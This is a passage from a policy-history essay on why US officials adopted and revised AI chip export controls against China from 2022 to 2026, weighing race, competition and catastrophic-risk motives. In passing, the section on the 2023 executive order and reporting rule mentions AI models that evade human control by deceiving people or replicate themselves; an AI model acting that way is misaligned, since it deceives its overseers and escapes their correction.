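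So the argument that convinced Buchanan differed from the one he thought sufficient to justify the policy. His belief in compute is close to the race motive, but he and his colleagues argued for the controls to others on the basis of competition. The Carnegie Endowment gives the race a much larger role, reporting that Biden officials saw technology restrictions as essential to winning the race to AGI. Buchanan may have been describing the minimum case for the controls, and the officials Carnegie interviewed may have been describing what they hoped to achieve.

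Buchanan also said that a lead over China "buys us time" and that the United States would deserve no credit if it wasted that time. People who support chip controls for safety reasons also want to gain time, but they want developers to use it to make AI safe, while Buchanan wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to use it to adopt AI. He compared the danger of wasting the lead to the history of the tank, which Britain and France invented but Germany learned to use better. He says he also cares about AI safety, but he did not offer it as the purpose of the lead.

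In a 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Sullivan said the original impetus for the controls was to avoid giving a serious competitor an input for its national security advantage. His examples included a chip in a weapon system and a chip for building very powerful AI that brings "a massive military and intelligence advantage". The second example also involves a race to build powerful AI, and later in the interview he brought up AGI himself and said he would like the United States to win that race.

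He sorted the issues that AI raises into security, economic, social and existential questions. Under security he included cyberattacks and biological threats from non-state groups, so he recognised the danger of catastrophic misuse, but he did not connect it with the controls, which he explained entirely in terms of China. He set the existential questions apart as "too imponderable at the moment". He took them seriously but felt less equipped to answer them than to deal with more immediate problems. He was describing his thinking in 2025, but these questions probably concerned him no more in 2021, when AI was much weaker.

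One of his remarks makes this less certain. The host asked about the "scary demos" that people in AI safety show to politicians, such as a chatbot that tries to help someone make a biological weapon. Sullivan replied that demonstrations early in his time in office "definitely made an impression on me". He did not say who gave them or what they showed. His point was that seeing what a language model can do has more effect than hearing about it. The demonstrations could equally have made him fear misuse or want the technology for the United States.

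| Statement | Motive |
|---|---|
| McGuire: AI would improve very fast, so the United States should be as far ahead as possible | Race |
| McGuire: the policy would pay off whether or not scaling held | Competition, with the race as a possible bonus |
| Buchanan: compute was the key to AI and to its effect on international affairs | Race |
| Buchanan: the controls were sound independent of AGI | Competition |
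| Sullivan: do not hand a competitor an input to military advantage | Competition |
| Sullivan: AI would transform basically everything, so the United States needed a lead in compute | Race |

None of the three gave fear of misuse by anyone, or of losing control of AI, as a reason for the October 2022 rule.

### How far to trust these accounts

These interviews all took place in 2025 or 2026, more than two and a half years after the rule. By then the officials had reason to exaggerate their foresight. Nvidia had become the most valuable company in the world, and Mallaby told McGuire that the policy had shown "quite some foresight". Chivvis and Hsia warn that the officials they interviewed may have inflated their own importance.

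The officials also had reason to play down any fear they had of AI. "Doomer" had become a political insult, and Sullivan complained that too little analysis went "beyond the headline or the whiz bang or the doomerism". He was defending the controls against the Trump administration, which had agreed to let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to China. An argument about the Chinese military was more likely to win over Republicans than one about extinction.

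McGuire's admission that he had been unsure about scaling is quite credible, because it makes him look less prescient. Sullivan's claim that "we had conviction" is more doubtful, partly because he has also said that language models changed how officials thought about the controls. Buchanan's remark about AGI conveniently helps him defend the policy to people who think AGI is hype, but it fits the rule's preamble, which is mostly about military uses.

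The best check is what Chhabra said at Brookings on 30 September 2022, a week before the rule and two months before ChatGPT. When the moderator asked about the new restrictions on Nvidia, Chhabra said they applied only to the most advanced AI chips. He explained that they depended on both a chip's computing power and the speed of its connections, because what mattered was what the chips could do in large numbers. He was concerned about what "some countries" might do with them, and mentioned modelling, large language models and weapons development.

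Chhabra's answer gives important support to the later accounts. In September 2022, when few people outside the field were talking about large language models, the official who did most to design the controls named them as a reason for restricting chips. His attention to large groups of connected chips also fits a belief in scaling. But he did not say what was worrying about language models, and his phrase "some countries" suggests that the worry depended on who had them. He concluded that the restrictions were consistent with maintaining technology leadership. He had good reason to say little because the rule was not yet public, so his silence about catastrophe is weaker evidence than his mention of language models.

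What these officials wrote before they took office complicates the picture. Buchanan argued in a 2020 article, by his own summary, that policymakers should stop focusing on data and start focusing on computing power, so he did not invent this conviction afterwards. But Matheny had proposed controls on chipmaking equipment in January 2019, a year before Kaplan and colleagues published their paper, so that paper cannot have inspired the original idea. Three months after the paper appeared, Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn still favored selling China advanced chips for peaceful commercial use, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that any large stock of computing power in China was a threat.

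Khan later helped design a rule that stopped most of those sales. He may have changed his mind because of the scaling laws and GPT-3. He may also have concluded, as Flynn had suggested, that a chip ban would work once China could no longer get the machines to make its own chips. The group's views on chips seem to have hardened between the spring of 2020 and the summer of 2021.

Classified records may contain better evidence. The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy* reports that in 2022 Sullivan assembled officials from several agencies for a planning exercise run from the White House Situation Room. They considered how an AI arms race between the United States and China might develop, including trade wars, real wars and "possibly even the arrival of AGI". If the report is right, senior officials thought human-level AI was worth planning for at about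 the time of the rule.

But the exercise is weak evidence about why they adopted the controls. It was about a contest with China, which fits the race motive better than fear of AI itself. Sullivan also told The Verge that the scenarios had assumed the export controls would continue, so the exercise probably came after Biden had approved them. In the same interview, Sullivan criticised the Trump administration for largely abandoning "the safety agenda", but praised it for continuing to work on the risk that AI will help people make biological weapons. He treated that work as separate from the chip controls, which he discussed as a way to keep an advantage over China.

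### Would the rule have covered AI chips anyway?

The United States would almost certainly have restricted chipmaking equipment even if nobody in the White House had expected transformative AI, because those controls had plenty of other supporters. It is less clear that it would have restricted AI chips. The Wire China describes them as a "critical extension" of the equipment plan, which suggests someone had to argue separately for including them.

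There was a good argument for the controls that did not involve transformative AI. The Obama administration had already tried to keep Intel's processors out of Chinese military supercomputers, but shell companies got around that narrower ban. The Pentagon was worried that the Chinese military was catching up. Chinese forces could use AI chips to process signals, guide weapons and simulate explosions even if AI never came close to human abilities. Buchanan says these uses were enough to justify the controls, and they are the ones BIS wrote about. On this view, either the competition motive or the race motive would have been sufficient on its own.

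The rule's design gives some reason to doubt that the competition motive alone would have led to the same rule. The chip threshold suits AI training better than weapons simulation, which a separate supercomputer control covered. Officials concerned with AI in drones and radar would have had less reason to single out chips that work well in very large groups. The rule makes most sense if its designers thought that whoever trained the largest models would gain something important.

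Opposition to the controls also suggests that officials' beliefs about compute mattered. The Treasury and Commerce objected, Nvidia lobbied hard, and the controls meant giving up sales in a huge market. If the NSC's staff hadn't believed that compute would soon matter far more than it did in 2021, they would have had a weaker case and less reason to fight for it. They might have won only a ban on chips for military supercomputers, or a general limit that allowed the A100. Buchanan may well be right that the policy was sound without AGI, but there are many sound policies that governments don't adopt.

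So the expectation of powerful AI probably affected the chip controls through the race motive, at least in how broad they were and how soon they came. The same test gives a different result for fear of catastrophe, because officials with the same forecast but no worry about misuse or loss of control would still have had every reason they have given for the October 2022 rule.

People worried about catastrophe contributed to the forecast. Dario Amodei, who later wrote at length about the dangers of AI, guided the research behind the 2020 scaling-laws paper, and Buchanan credits the paper to him and "the team that later founded Anthropic". *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) cites work from 2017 that had already shown that the performance of AI models often changes predictably with size, data and compute. But the 2020 paper was the one that persuaded Buchanan, and he concluded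 from it that the United States should have more compute than China.

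## What changed in October 2023, and why

By the time BIS revised its rule in October 2023, the open letter calling for a pause and the statement on extinction had made warnings about AI widely known. If these warnings affected chip policy, the revised rule should differ from the first in ways that they explain better than the year's other events do. Those other events are a strong alternative explanation, because within weeks of the first rule Nvidia had a legal way to keep selling China nearly the same chips.

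### How Nvidia got around the first rule

The October 2022 rule covered only chips that reached both its thresholds, 4,800 for processing and 600 gigabytes per second for links to other chips, so Nvidia could avoid it by staying below one of them. Nvidia announced the A800 in November 2022, keeping the full processing power of the A100 but cutting the transfer rate from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The next spring it did the same with its newest chip, the H100. The modified version, the H800, was as fast as the H100 at the arithmetic used in AI, but its links were less than half as fast.

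The H800 was the more embarrassing of the two for BIS. BIS had written the first rule to block sales of the A100 to China, but less than a year later Chinese companies could legally buy a chip with about three times the A100's score of 4,992. The H800 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is 989 × 16, or about 15,800.

Slower links delay training, because chips that train a model together constantly exchange results and sit idle while they wait for one another. But engineers can reduce the delay by arranging the work so that the chips communicate less, or calculate while they wait. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security said it had learned that some chips outside the first rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It also cited reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled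 chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centres abroad.

### The new thresholds

BIS dropped the transfer-rate condition. (In a reply to one commenter BIS wrote that it was keeping it, but the new entry on the control list contains no such condition, and with one the A800 would have stayed legal.) It kept the processing score under a new name, total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length

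The TPP formula includes a 2 because chip companies count each multiply-and-add step as two operations. TPP therefore equals the old score when both are calculated from the speeds on a company's data sheet. The main threshold stayed at 4,800.

With that threshold alone, a designer could have made smaller chips that each scored less than 4,800, and a buyer could have linked more of them together. BIS added a second measure to prevent this:

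performance density = TPP / chip area in square millimetres

Only processing circuits made with three-dimensional transistors count towards the area, which in practice means circuits from fairly advanced factories. An A100 has an area of about 826 square millimetres, so its density is 4,992 / 826, or about 6.0. If Nvidia cut the design in half, the score would fall to 2,496, well under the threshold, but the area would also halve, leaving the density at about 6.0. BIS put the density limit at 5.92, so the half-sized chip would need a licence. A quarter-sized one would not, because BIS ignored density for chips that score less than 1,600.

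For chips meant for data centres, the two measures produce the following rules on sales to China.

| TPP | Performance density | What the seller must do |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Get a licence, which BIS will presume to deny |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | The same |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notify BIS, which has 25 days to object |
| 1,600 or more, but under 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | The same |
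| Anything else | | Nothing under this control |

BIS applied looser rules to other chips, such as those in gaming computers. Chips below the 4,800 threshold were exempt, and sellers could use the notification procedure for chips above it.

The A800 and H800 both score more than 4,800, so both needed a licence under the new rule. Nvidia then designed a third chip for China, the H20, which performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its score is 148 × 16 = 2,368. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.9.

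| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Licence for China, 2022 rule | Licence for China, 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | No | No |

The H20 misses the notification tier by 32 points of TPP, or a little over 1 percent, and it is also below the density of 3.2 that would have put it there anyway. Nvidia had evidently designed to the thresholds again. It could even give the H20 faster links than the A100 has, because neither rule restricted the links of a chip with so low a score. Chris McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that he thought leaving the H20 unrestricted was an oversight. (The Trump administration blocked it in April 2025 and soon changed its mind.)

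These changes look like an attempt to close a loophole in the first rule. The A800 explains why BIS dropped the transfer rate, and the obvious next workaround explains why it added the density measure. BIS also extended the controls to chips that score only 1,600, saying that chips below the old limits were still useful for training advanced AI "with military applications". An official who had never heard the spring's warnings would have supported all of this, as might one who was alarmed by them.

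### More countries, but still aimed at China

The longer list of countries is more interesting as possible evidence of concern about AI itself. In 2022 the new licence requirement for AI chips applied only to China, which was a reason to doubt that its drafters feared misuse regardless of who the user was. In 2023 BIS extended it to dozens of other countries from three existing lists, which covered national security concerns, missile proliferation and US arms embargoes, but left out close US partners.

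BIS's plans for reviewing licence applications suggest that the rule was still aimed at China. BIS would presume approval for most of the added countries. It would presume denial for sales to China and other countries under an arms embargo, and for sales in the added countries to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of those places. Such a company now needed a licence even in an allied country, so a Chinese company would need one to fill a data centre in Germany with A100s, while a Saudi company could expect permission to do the same in Riyadh.

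BIS said it lengthened the list because of diversion, the risk that chips might reach China through third countries, "particularly those with AI commercial and research ties to the PRC". It wanted to stop Chinese companies from building data centres elsewhere and training their models there. Gregory Allen had complained about this gap in October 2022. Through the licences, BIS would also see where large numbers of chips were going in the added countries, which would help anyone worried about a reckless developer. But BIS did not ask how buyers would use AI safely, and it still let companies in most allied countries buy as many chips as they liked.

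### The reasons BIS gave, old and new

BIS repeated most of its 2022 reasons and added others, mostly about AI models. In the first rule, it had hardly distinguished models from the computers that run them.

| Subject | October 2022 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Military planning and logistics | Advanced computers make them faster and more accurate | AI models do so |
| Weapons design | Supercomputers help with nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles | AI models can also improve the design and use of such weapons |
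| Surveillance | China uses AI to monitor its citizens | Repeated, with Xinjiang as an example |
| China's aims | To lead the world in AI by 2030 | To surpass the United States and its allies militarily |
| Large AI models as a concern in themselves | Absent | Present, because of their military uses |
| Keeping as large a lead as possible | Absent | Present, in a reply about Sullivan's speech |
| Terrorists using AI, accidents, loss of control | Absent | Absent from BIS's own reasons |

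In the main addition, early in the preamble, BIS wrote that advanced AI models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. It said China wanted the chips to develop such models so that it could overtake the American military. BIS had thus shifted its argument from mainly what China could compute, in 2022, to what China could do with a trained model.

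Later in the preamble BIS called "large dual-use AI foundation models with capabilities of concern" particularly problematic. Foundation models are large models that people can adapt to many tasks, and dual-use ones have both civilian and military uses. BIS said that using these models could lead to better weapons of mass destruction. It went straight on to military decision-making and China's ambitions, although the sentence about weapons, read alone, would also fit a fear that AI might help a terrorist group build one. The uses BIS then listed for the most advanced models included autonomous combat systems, target recognition, guidance for hypersonic missiles, and cyber attacks.

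Nvidia's workaround doesn't easily explain this wording, because BIS needed only a new formula to stop the A800, not a theory about foundation models. People worried about extreme risks had been talking all summer about "frontier" models and their dangerous capabilities, and BIS now used similar language. Thirteen days later, President Biden's executive order on AI used almost the same phrase, "dual-use foundation model", for systems that might help a novice make a biological weapon or might evade human control.

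By October 2023 the administration had both the vocabulary of AI risk and official reasons for concern about it, but BIS used only the vocabulary. Its failure to mention terrorists is more significant than it was in 2022, when perhaps nobody in government had drafted a sentence about them. In 2023 others in the administration were about to publish one, and preventing terrorism was still among the purposes Congress had set for export controls. BIS's failure to mention loss of control has little significance, because that would still have been a strange subject for a rule about China.

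Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's account of the rule matched its text. She told reporters that the goal was, as always, to limit China's access to chips that could bring breakthroughs in AI and in the computers its military needs. She denied that the administration wanted to hurt China's economy, and said she expected to update the controls at least once a year. In the department's announcement, she said the changes would close off ways around the controls while keeping the focus on military applications. In these statements, she did not present the rule as a response to new dangers from AI.

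### What the public had told BIS

BIS received 43 comments on the first rule, sorted them into 78 topics, and answered each one. Nearly all are about the burden on business. Companies asked whether a network switch counts as a computer, how to count operations, and what an American employee of a foreign firm may sign.

One comment comes close to an argument from catastrophic risk. The commenter thought that monitoring the production of supercomputers and AI would benefit the whole world, because they might otherwise "fall into the wrong hands and become a threat to the world at large". BIS's entire response was "BIS agrees", so someone at the agency was evidently comfortable with the idea. But the commenter had praised the rule for addressing military uses, and two words of agreement in such a long document are weak evidence that concern about AI risk motivated the rule.

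Another commenter expected China to face growing pressure to stay at the frontier of AI and to try every workable way of doing so. This is the race motive, and BIS responded by citing China's military-civil fusion policy and its treatment of the Uyghurs. A third commenter wanted closer ties with China to reduce the risk of war. No commenter in BIS's summary mentioned accidents or loss of control.

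That absence is weaker evidence than it looks. The comment period closed at the end of January 2023, almost two months before the open letter calling for a pause, so no commenter could have been reacting to that spring's warnings. People who wanted to influence the White House on AI also had better ways to do it than writing to an export agency.

BIS's answer to one commenter bears on what it thought the controls were for. The commenter cited research showing that China's weapons mostly run on older chips made in China, which American controls would hardly affect. That raised the question of why the best chips should be restricted for military advantage. BIS conceded that some Chinese weapons may not need advanced chips, but said that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers that help design weapons do. It did not argue in this reply that advanced AI was dangerous or decisive in itself.

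### Why the second rule came out as it did

The workaround explains most of the new thresholds, but BIS still had to choose how strict to be, and officials argued about that for months. Four former officials told The Wire China that the dispute was over how powerful a chip Nvidia could sell to China. One person said the Commerce Department under Raimondo proposed allowing a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, but the three other agencies and the White House rejected the proposal. Raimondo did favour extending the controls to more countries.

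This detail comes from one unnamed source, but it fits what others have said about 2021, when Commerce also wanted milder controls. If Commerce had won, China could have kept buying chips about as good as the A800, and what Nvidia could sell would have changed little despite a year of alarm about AI. The outcome was open, so fear of AI itself could have made a real difference if it strengthened the stricter side. The Wire China doesn't report that anyone used this fear as an argument, but it does describe Nvidia's lobbying against the controls. According to a former Commerce official, the company "wanted no line to be drawn" and might have had more success by arguing about where to draw it.

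Ben Buchanan's recollection also suggests that the motive stayed the same. He told ChinaTalk that, given another chance, the White House would have used the 2023 density measure in the first rule. He was discussing technical mistakes he would like to correct, and he said the "core intuition and motivation" had held up well. If he is right, the second rule was largely what its designers would have wanted in 2022 had they understood the chips better. In that case, a change of motive isn't needed to explain the rule, and its use of the density measure isn't evidence that the later warnings worked.

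Jake Sullivan described a greater change. He told The Cognitive Revolution that language models "made us think differently about what exactly is inside the yard", referring to the administration's "small yard, high fence" approach of strict controls on a few technologies. He didn't mention the October 2023 rule, but that is where the effect would most likely appear, and the new preamble's attention to trained models is consistent with what he said.

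Sullivan was crediting the progress of AI, though, not the people who warned about it. The two are easy to confuse because GPT-4 came out eight days before the open letter, and its abilities were part of what alarmed the signatories. But an official who tried GPT-4 and thought mainly of what the Chinese army could do with it would have reached Sullivan's conclusion without reading any letter. He said that language models affected the "basic calculus of national security advantage", which is about who has the technology. When he spoke of AI risks that challenge both countries, he mentioned a dialogue the administration had opened with China, but didn't connect it with chips.

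BIS might have left the main thresholds alone in 2023 if Nvidia had not made the A800 and H800. If language models had not progressed, BIS would probably still have closed the loophole those chips used, but with a preamble more like the 2022 rule's and perhaps with less support for stricter controls. It is much harder to name a restriction in the 2023 rule that BIS would have dropped if nobody had warned of catastrophe.

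### Amodei's testimony and the chips BIS asked about

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the best-known attempt to connect the warnings with chips. In July 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI might let many more people carry out large-scale biological attacks. His first recommendation was to secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment and chips to the models stored on the servers of companies like his own, in order to maintain the American lead and keep the technology from bad actors. He also asked for a system to test and audit powerful new models.

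Three months before the second rule, Amodei publicly argued to senators that catastrophic risk was a reason for chip controls. But the part of his advice that BIS followed was already policy, and the rule doesn't include the parts that would have been new, protecting the models themselves and testing them for dangerous abilities. His testimony may have given senators another reason to support the controls, but it explains little about what BIS wrote that isn't already explained by the A800, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the first rule. Sullivan has said that he met the leaders of all the frontier AI companies while in office, so Amodei had other chances to make his case, but Sullivan didn't say what they told him about chips.

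The likeliest traces of the risk debate are in two of the questions that BIS put to the public at the end of the preamble. In one, it asked for ways to build chips that nobody could use to train large foundation models "with capabilities of concern". It would exempt such chips from the controls. BIS sketched a design in which a manufacturer would sell a sealed set of up to 256 AI chips, with fast links inside the set and an outside connection of no more than 1 gigabyte per second in at least one direction. That is one four-hundredth of the A800's transfer rate, so a buyer with a hundred sets could not usefully combine them to train one very large model. The chips in a set would authenticate one another by cryptographic signature, with the secret keys locked in tamper-proof hardware.

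This is unusual for an export rule. The officials who wrote it were thinking about which models a buyer could train, and were willing to let China have powerful chips if it could use them only for small or medium models. Researchers who fear catastrophe have been interested in such devices as a possible way to restrict dangerous training anywhere. Some of those researchers may well have helped shape the question. That same month, according to the Washington Examiner, Jason Matheny told colleagues at RAND that its analyses had informed new export controls.

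The proposal also had commercial appeal, because it would have let Nvidia keep selling in a huge market without giving China the means to train the best models. That was roughly the compromise Commerce had been looking for. The exemption would have mattered only where a chip needed a licence, so American and most allied buyers could have kept using unrestricted chips. People worried about AI itself may have suggested the idea, but BIS used it to deal with China.

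### What became of the cloud question

BIS's other telling question to the public was what more it should do about cloud computing. The first rule had left Chinese developers free to rent chips that they could not import, and one commenter had pointed out that China could move its work to computers in other countries, perhaps including the United States. BIS replied that it shared this concern. In October 2023 it stopped Chinese companies from freely buying the chips for data centres abroad, but not from renting time in data centres owned by others.

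The wording of that question is closer to catastrophic-risk concern than anything else in the rule. BIS asked about customers who use the cloud to develop large foundation models "with potential capabilities of concern", and suggested identifying the models by their size, their training data and the computing power used to train them. As written, the question covers customers in any country, including the United States. But elsewhere in the preamble, BIS referred to the same question when it discussed China's use of the cloud to undermine the controls, so China was at least the main reason for asking.

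In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of all their foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyber attacks. The Biden administration never brought the rule into force. Shortly before leaving office it set some limits on training in the cloud, but the Trump administration withdrew them, as McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations in 2026. He said that the Chinese company DeepSeek could legally train its next model entirely on Microsoft's, Amazon's or Google's computers.

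McGuire described an argument for continuing to let Chinese developers rent American computers. The United States can cut off their access at any time, whereas chips that have reached China keep working for years after exports stop. His host, Sebastian Mallaby, pointed out that a cloud company can cut off a Chinese developer only if it knows which customer that is, and developers can hide behind front companies. McGuire thought the argument had once had some force but no longer held because AI had become too capable.

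In June 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would let cloud companies voluntarily report to the Commerce Department any suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. Gottheimer complained that China was "simply renting what they can't buy", according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

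The Commerce Department issued a rule on 16 November 2026 that blocks Chinese AI firms and other restricted organisations from using advanced American AI chips remotely, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Moolenaar welcomed it as a way to protect "America's lead in the AI race". Kurland's *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (2026), a discussion held by the Center for Strategic and International Studies two days later, also presented the rule as a restriction on China. BIS had asked in 2023, more than three years before the rule, what kind of model a customer might be building, but the controls that followed depend on who the customer is.

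## Risk arguments in chip policy after 2023

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued an export rule that addressed the risks of AI no matter who used it. The Trump administration never enforced the rule, but it helps in judging the earlier ones because it shows how officials wrote once fear of misuse by anyone was among their stated reasons. Much of its language comes from the executive order on AI that Biden signed thirteen days after the October 2023 rule.

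### From an executive order to a reporting rule

The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general-purpose model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. Its three examples were making it much easier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyber attacks, and evading human control by deceiving people. These are concerns about AI risk in the strict sense, and the definition does not depend on which country built the model.

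The order also told the Commerce Department to collect information about such models from American developers, a job handled by its Bureau of Industry and Security. In *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the bureau proposed quarterly reports from any US company that was training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to within six months. At their top advertised speed, 10,000 A100s would need just over a year to perform that many. Owners of computing clusters above 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s, would also have to report. A cluster of that size could in theory train a 10^26-operation model in less than twelve days.

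BIS wanted to see the results of developers' safety tests. It asked about models that could replicate themselves, discover flaws in software, or help non-state groups obtain biological weapons. It also warned of "dangerous accidents" if products containing AI behaved unpredictably. BIS had not cited any of these risks as reasons for the chip rules.

The proposal was not an export control. BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information about industries that support national defence. BIS therefore explained at length that makers of tanks, satellites and radar would need AI models to remain competitive, and it treated unreliable or dangerous models as a problem for the defence industry.

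A law about supplying the armed forces is poorly suited to bioterrorism and self-replicating software, but BIS included both after the president told it to ask about dangerous models. Legal limits are therefore a weaker explanation for why BIS never mentioned terrorists in the chip rules, though officials who worried about terrorists may have thought the subject belonged elsewhere.

President Trump revoked the executive order on the day he took office in January 2025, and BIS never completed the reporting rule.

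### The framework of January 2025

By then the Bureau of Industry and Security had written the same ideas into export law. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide, with exceptions for close allies and small orders, and limited how many chips most other countries could buy. It also created the first export control on model weights.

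BIS wrote that AI models could "lower the barriers to entry for non-experts" to develop weapons of mass destruction. Its example was a model trained on chemical or biological data, which could give a novice instructions and help with troubleshooting. BIS cited a Department of Homeland Security finding that governments and non-state groups might benefit. This argument was missing in 2022 and 2023. BIS listed it alongside military and intelligence uses, cyber attacks and mass surveillance, but did not list people losing control of AI. It also quoted Congress's declaration that national security requires American leadership in science and technology.

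The weights control applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold as the reporting proposal. It covered only "closed" models, whose developers keep the weights private. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explained that models with freely available weights were exempt.

That exemption seems to leave a large gap in protection against terrorists, who could download an open model. Export law generally doesn't restrict published information, however, and at the time nobody had published a model that large. Some officials also saw benefits in openness. NTIA, another Commerce Department agency, had reported in 2024 that open weights reduce the power of a few large developers and let people use AI without sharing their data, though it acknowledged risks to national security and safety.

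This scope could reflect concern about AI itself, fear that China would steal American models, or both. Developers rarely sell the weights of their closed models and export them mainly by copying them to data centres abroad, so the control largely determined where companies could keep their best models. According to Akin Gump, BIS also imposed security conditions on higher-risk locations outside the United States where companies stored advanced models or built large clusters of chips. These measures make it harder to steal a model but do little to stop a customer from misusing it. Someone who wanted help with a weapon could still have used a model over the internet, because Commerce had long taken the view that remote access to software is not an export.

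Fear of theft therefore explains the design of the weights control better than fear of misuse by customers. But the two fears overlap, because a thief who has the weights can remove the developer's safeguards and pass the model on to anyone. An official who worried only about the Chinese army would not have needed to mention non-experts, and might have settled for a licence requirement for China and its likely intermediaries. Concern about misuse clearly contributed to the official reasons for the control, and probably to its worldwide reach.

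The worldwide licences for chips are harder to interpret. Like the longer country list of 2023, they would have let BIS see where large numbers of chips were going. They would also have made smuggling to China harder and kept most of the largest data centres in the United States and allied countries, which fits the race motive. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), described the framework as the product of a broad process across the government and expected its underlying aims to continue to motivate officials under Trump.

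### How the framework ended

Accounts differ on whether the Trump administration rescinded the framework or only declined to enforce it. The administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

The framework took legal effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule. According to the GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), the department wrote in one version of the press release that it had "announced" a rescission and in another that it had "initiated" one. The department later told the GAO that it had only begun the process. When the GAO issued its decision in May 2026, the framework was still in the Code of Federal Regulations and legally in effect, although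 the department was treating it as rescinded.

In February 2026, BIS sent the White House budget office a rule that, by its own earlier description, would rescind parts of the framework. It withdrew the rule in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS formally rescinded most of the framework, including the weights control, on 19 November 2026 in its rule on remote access to chips, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirmed. The weights control had been in the regulations for 22 months, and BIS had never enforced it.

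The public argument over the framework was mostly about business and American leadership. Jeffrey Kessler, who headed BIS under Trump, called Biden's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The Washington Times (2025) reported that he promised to share American AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries. It also reported that the chip industry had vehemently opposed the framework, while Anthropic had urged stronger controls.

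Sam Altman of OpenAI told Congress that "winning diffusion instead of stopping diffusion" seemed the right way to think about the issue, but that there should still be guardrails. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported that Lisa Su, the head of AMD, said her company was happy to see the Biden-era rule go and wanted simple rules that would help American technology spread. Altman had signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, so people who publicly share that concern can still disagree about export controls.

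### Selling the H20 and the H200

In April 2025, when the framework had yet to take effect in practice, the Trump administration restricted the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed to stay below the 2023 thresholds. The administration used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS impose a licence requirement on a single company without publishing a rule. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) noted that BIS sent Nvidia such letters in 2025 and was using them more and more. Nvidia told investors that the government had cited the risk that H20s would end up in Chinese supercomputers. That is the competition motive, and BIS had given much the same reason in 2022.

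The restriction lasted about three months. In July the administration said it would permit sales again, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump also agreed to H200 sales, this time for 25 percent of the revenue.

The H200 was a much bigger concession. It has the same processing power as the H100, so it scores about 15,800 under the 2023 formula, more than six times the H20's score and more than three times the main threshold. Unlike the H800, it has fast links to other chips. Trump had therefore agreed to let China buy a better chip than the two that BIS redesigned its rule to stop in 2023.

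Taking a share of the revenue does not make a chip less dangerous. Neither officials who feared that Chinese developers might cause a catastrophe nor those who thought the chips would decide a war would have had reason to accept payment for the risk. The revenue-sharing deals make most sense if the administration believed that sales would help the United States compete, or that the danger was small enough to trade for money.

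Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued in July 2025 that the United States should sell China chips good enough to keep its developers dependent on American technology, but not the best ones. Nvidia argued that if it could not sell in China, Huawei would take its customers and use the income to improve. Both arguments predate Trump's second term. In 2021 the Treasury had favoured keeping China dependent, and in 2019 Matheny had warned that a ban on chips would teach other countries to make their own.

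Defenders of the controls mainly answered that China would use the chips to catch up. Jake Sullivan, Chris McGuire, Ben Buchanan and Republicans in Congress all spoke of military advantage or the American lead. Dario Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The comparison depends on what kind of country is buying, and few people who make it would object to the United States having the same chips, though it may also suggest a fear of catastrophe. Both sides argued about how to stay ahead of China and hardly discussed the danger that AI might pose in American hands.

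### Anthropic, "doomers" and Biden's rules

Anthropic was the main exception, because it supported controls both to stay ahead in the AI race and to reduce catastrophic risk. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that denying chips to autocracies would slow them down by a few years, and that democracies could use some of that lead to build powerful AI more carefully and still stay ahead.

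Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the controls, because it competes with Chinese developers and buys or rents chips they want. Its support is therefore weak evidence of its motives, although Amodei had connected chip supply with biological attacks as early as 2023.

Nvidia and Trump officials, including David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, have blamed "doomers" or effective altruists for Biden's rules. The charge helps them politically, since a rule based on an eccentric fear is easier to discard than one meant to restrain the Chinese military. It might still be true, though much less so of the 2022 rule than of the 2025 framework.

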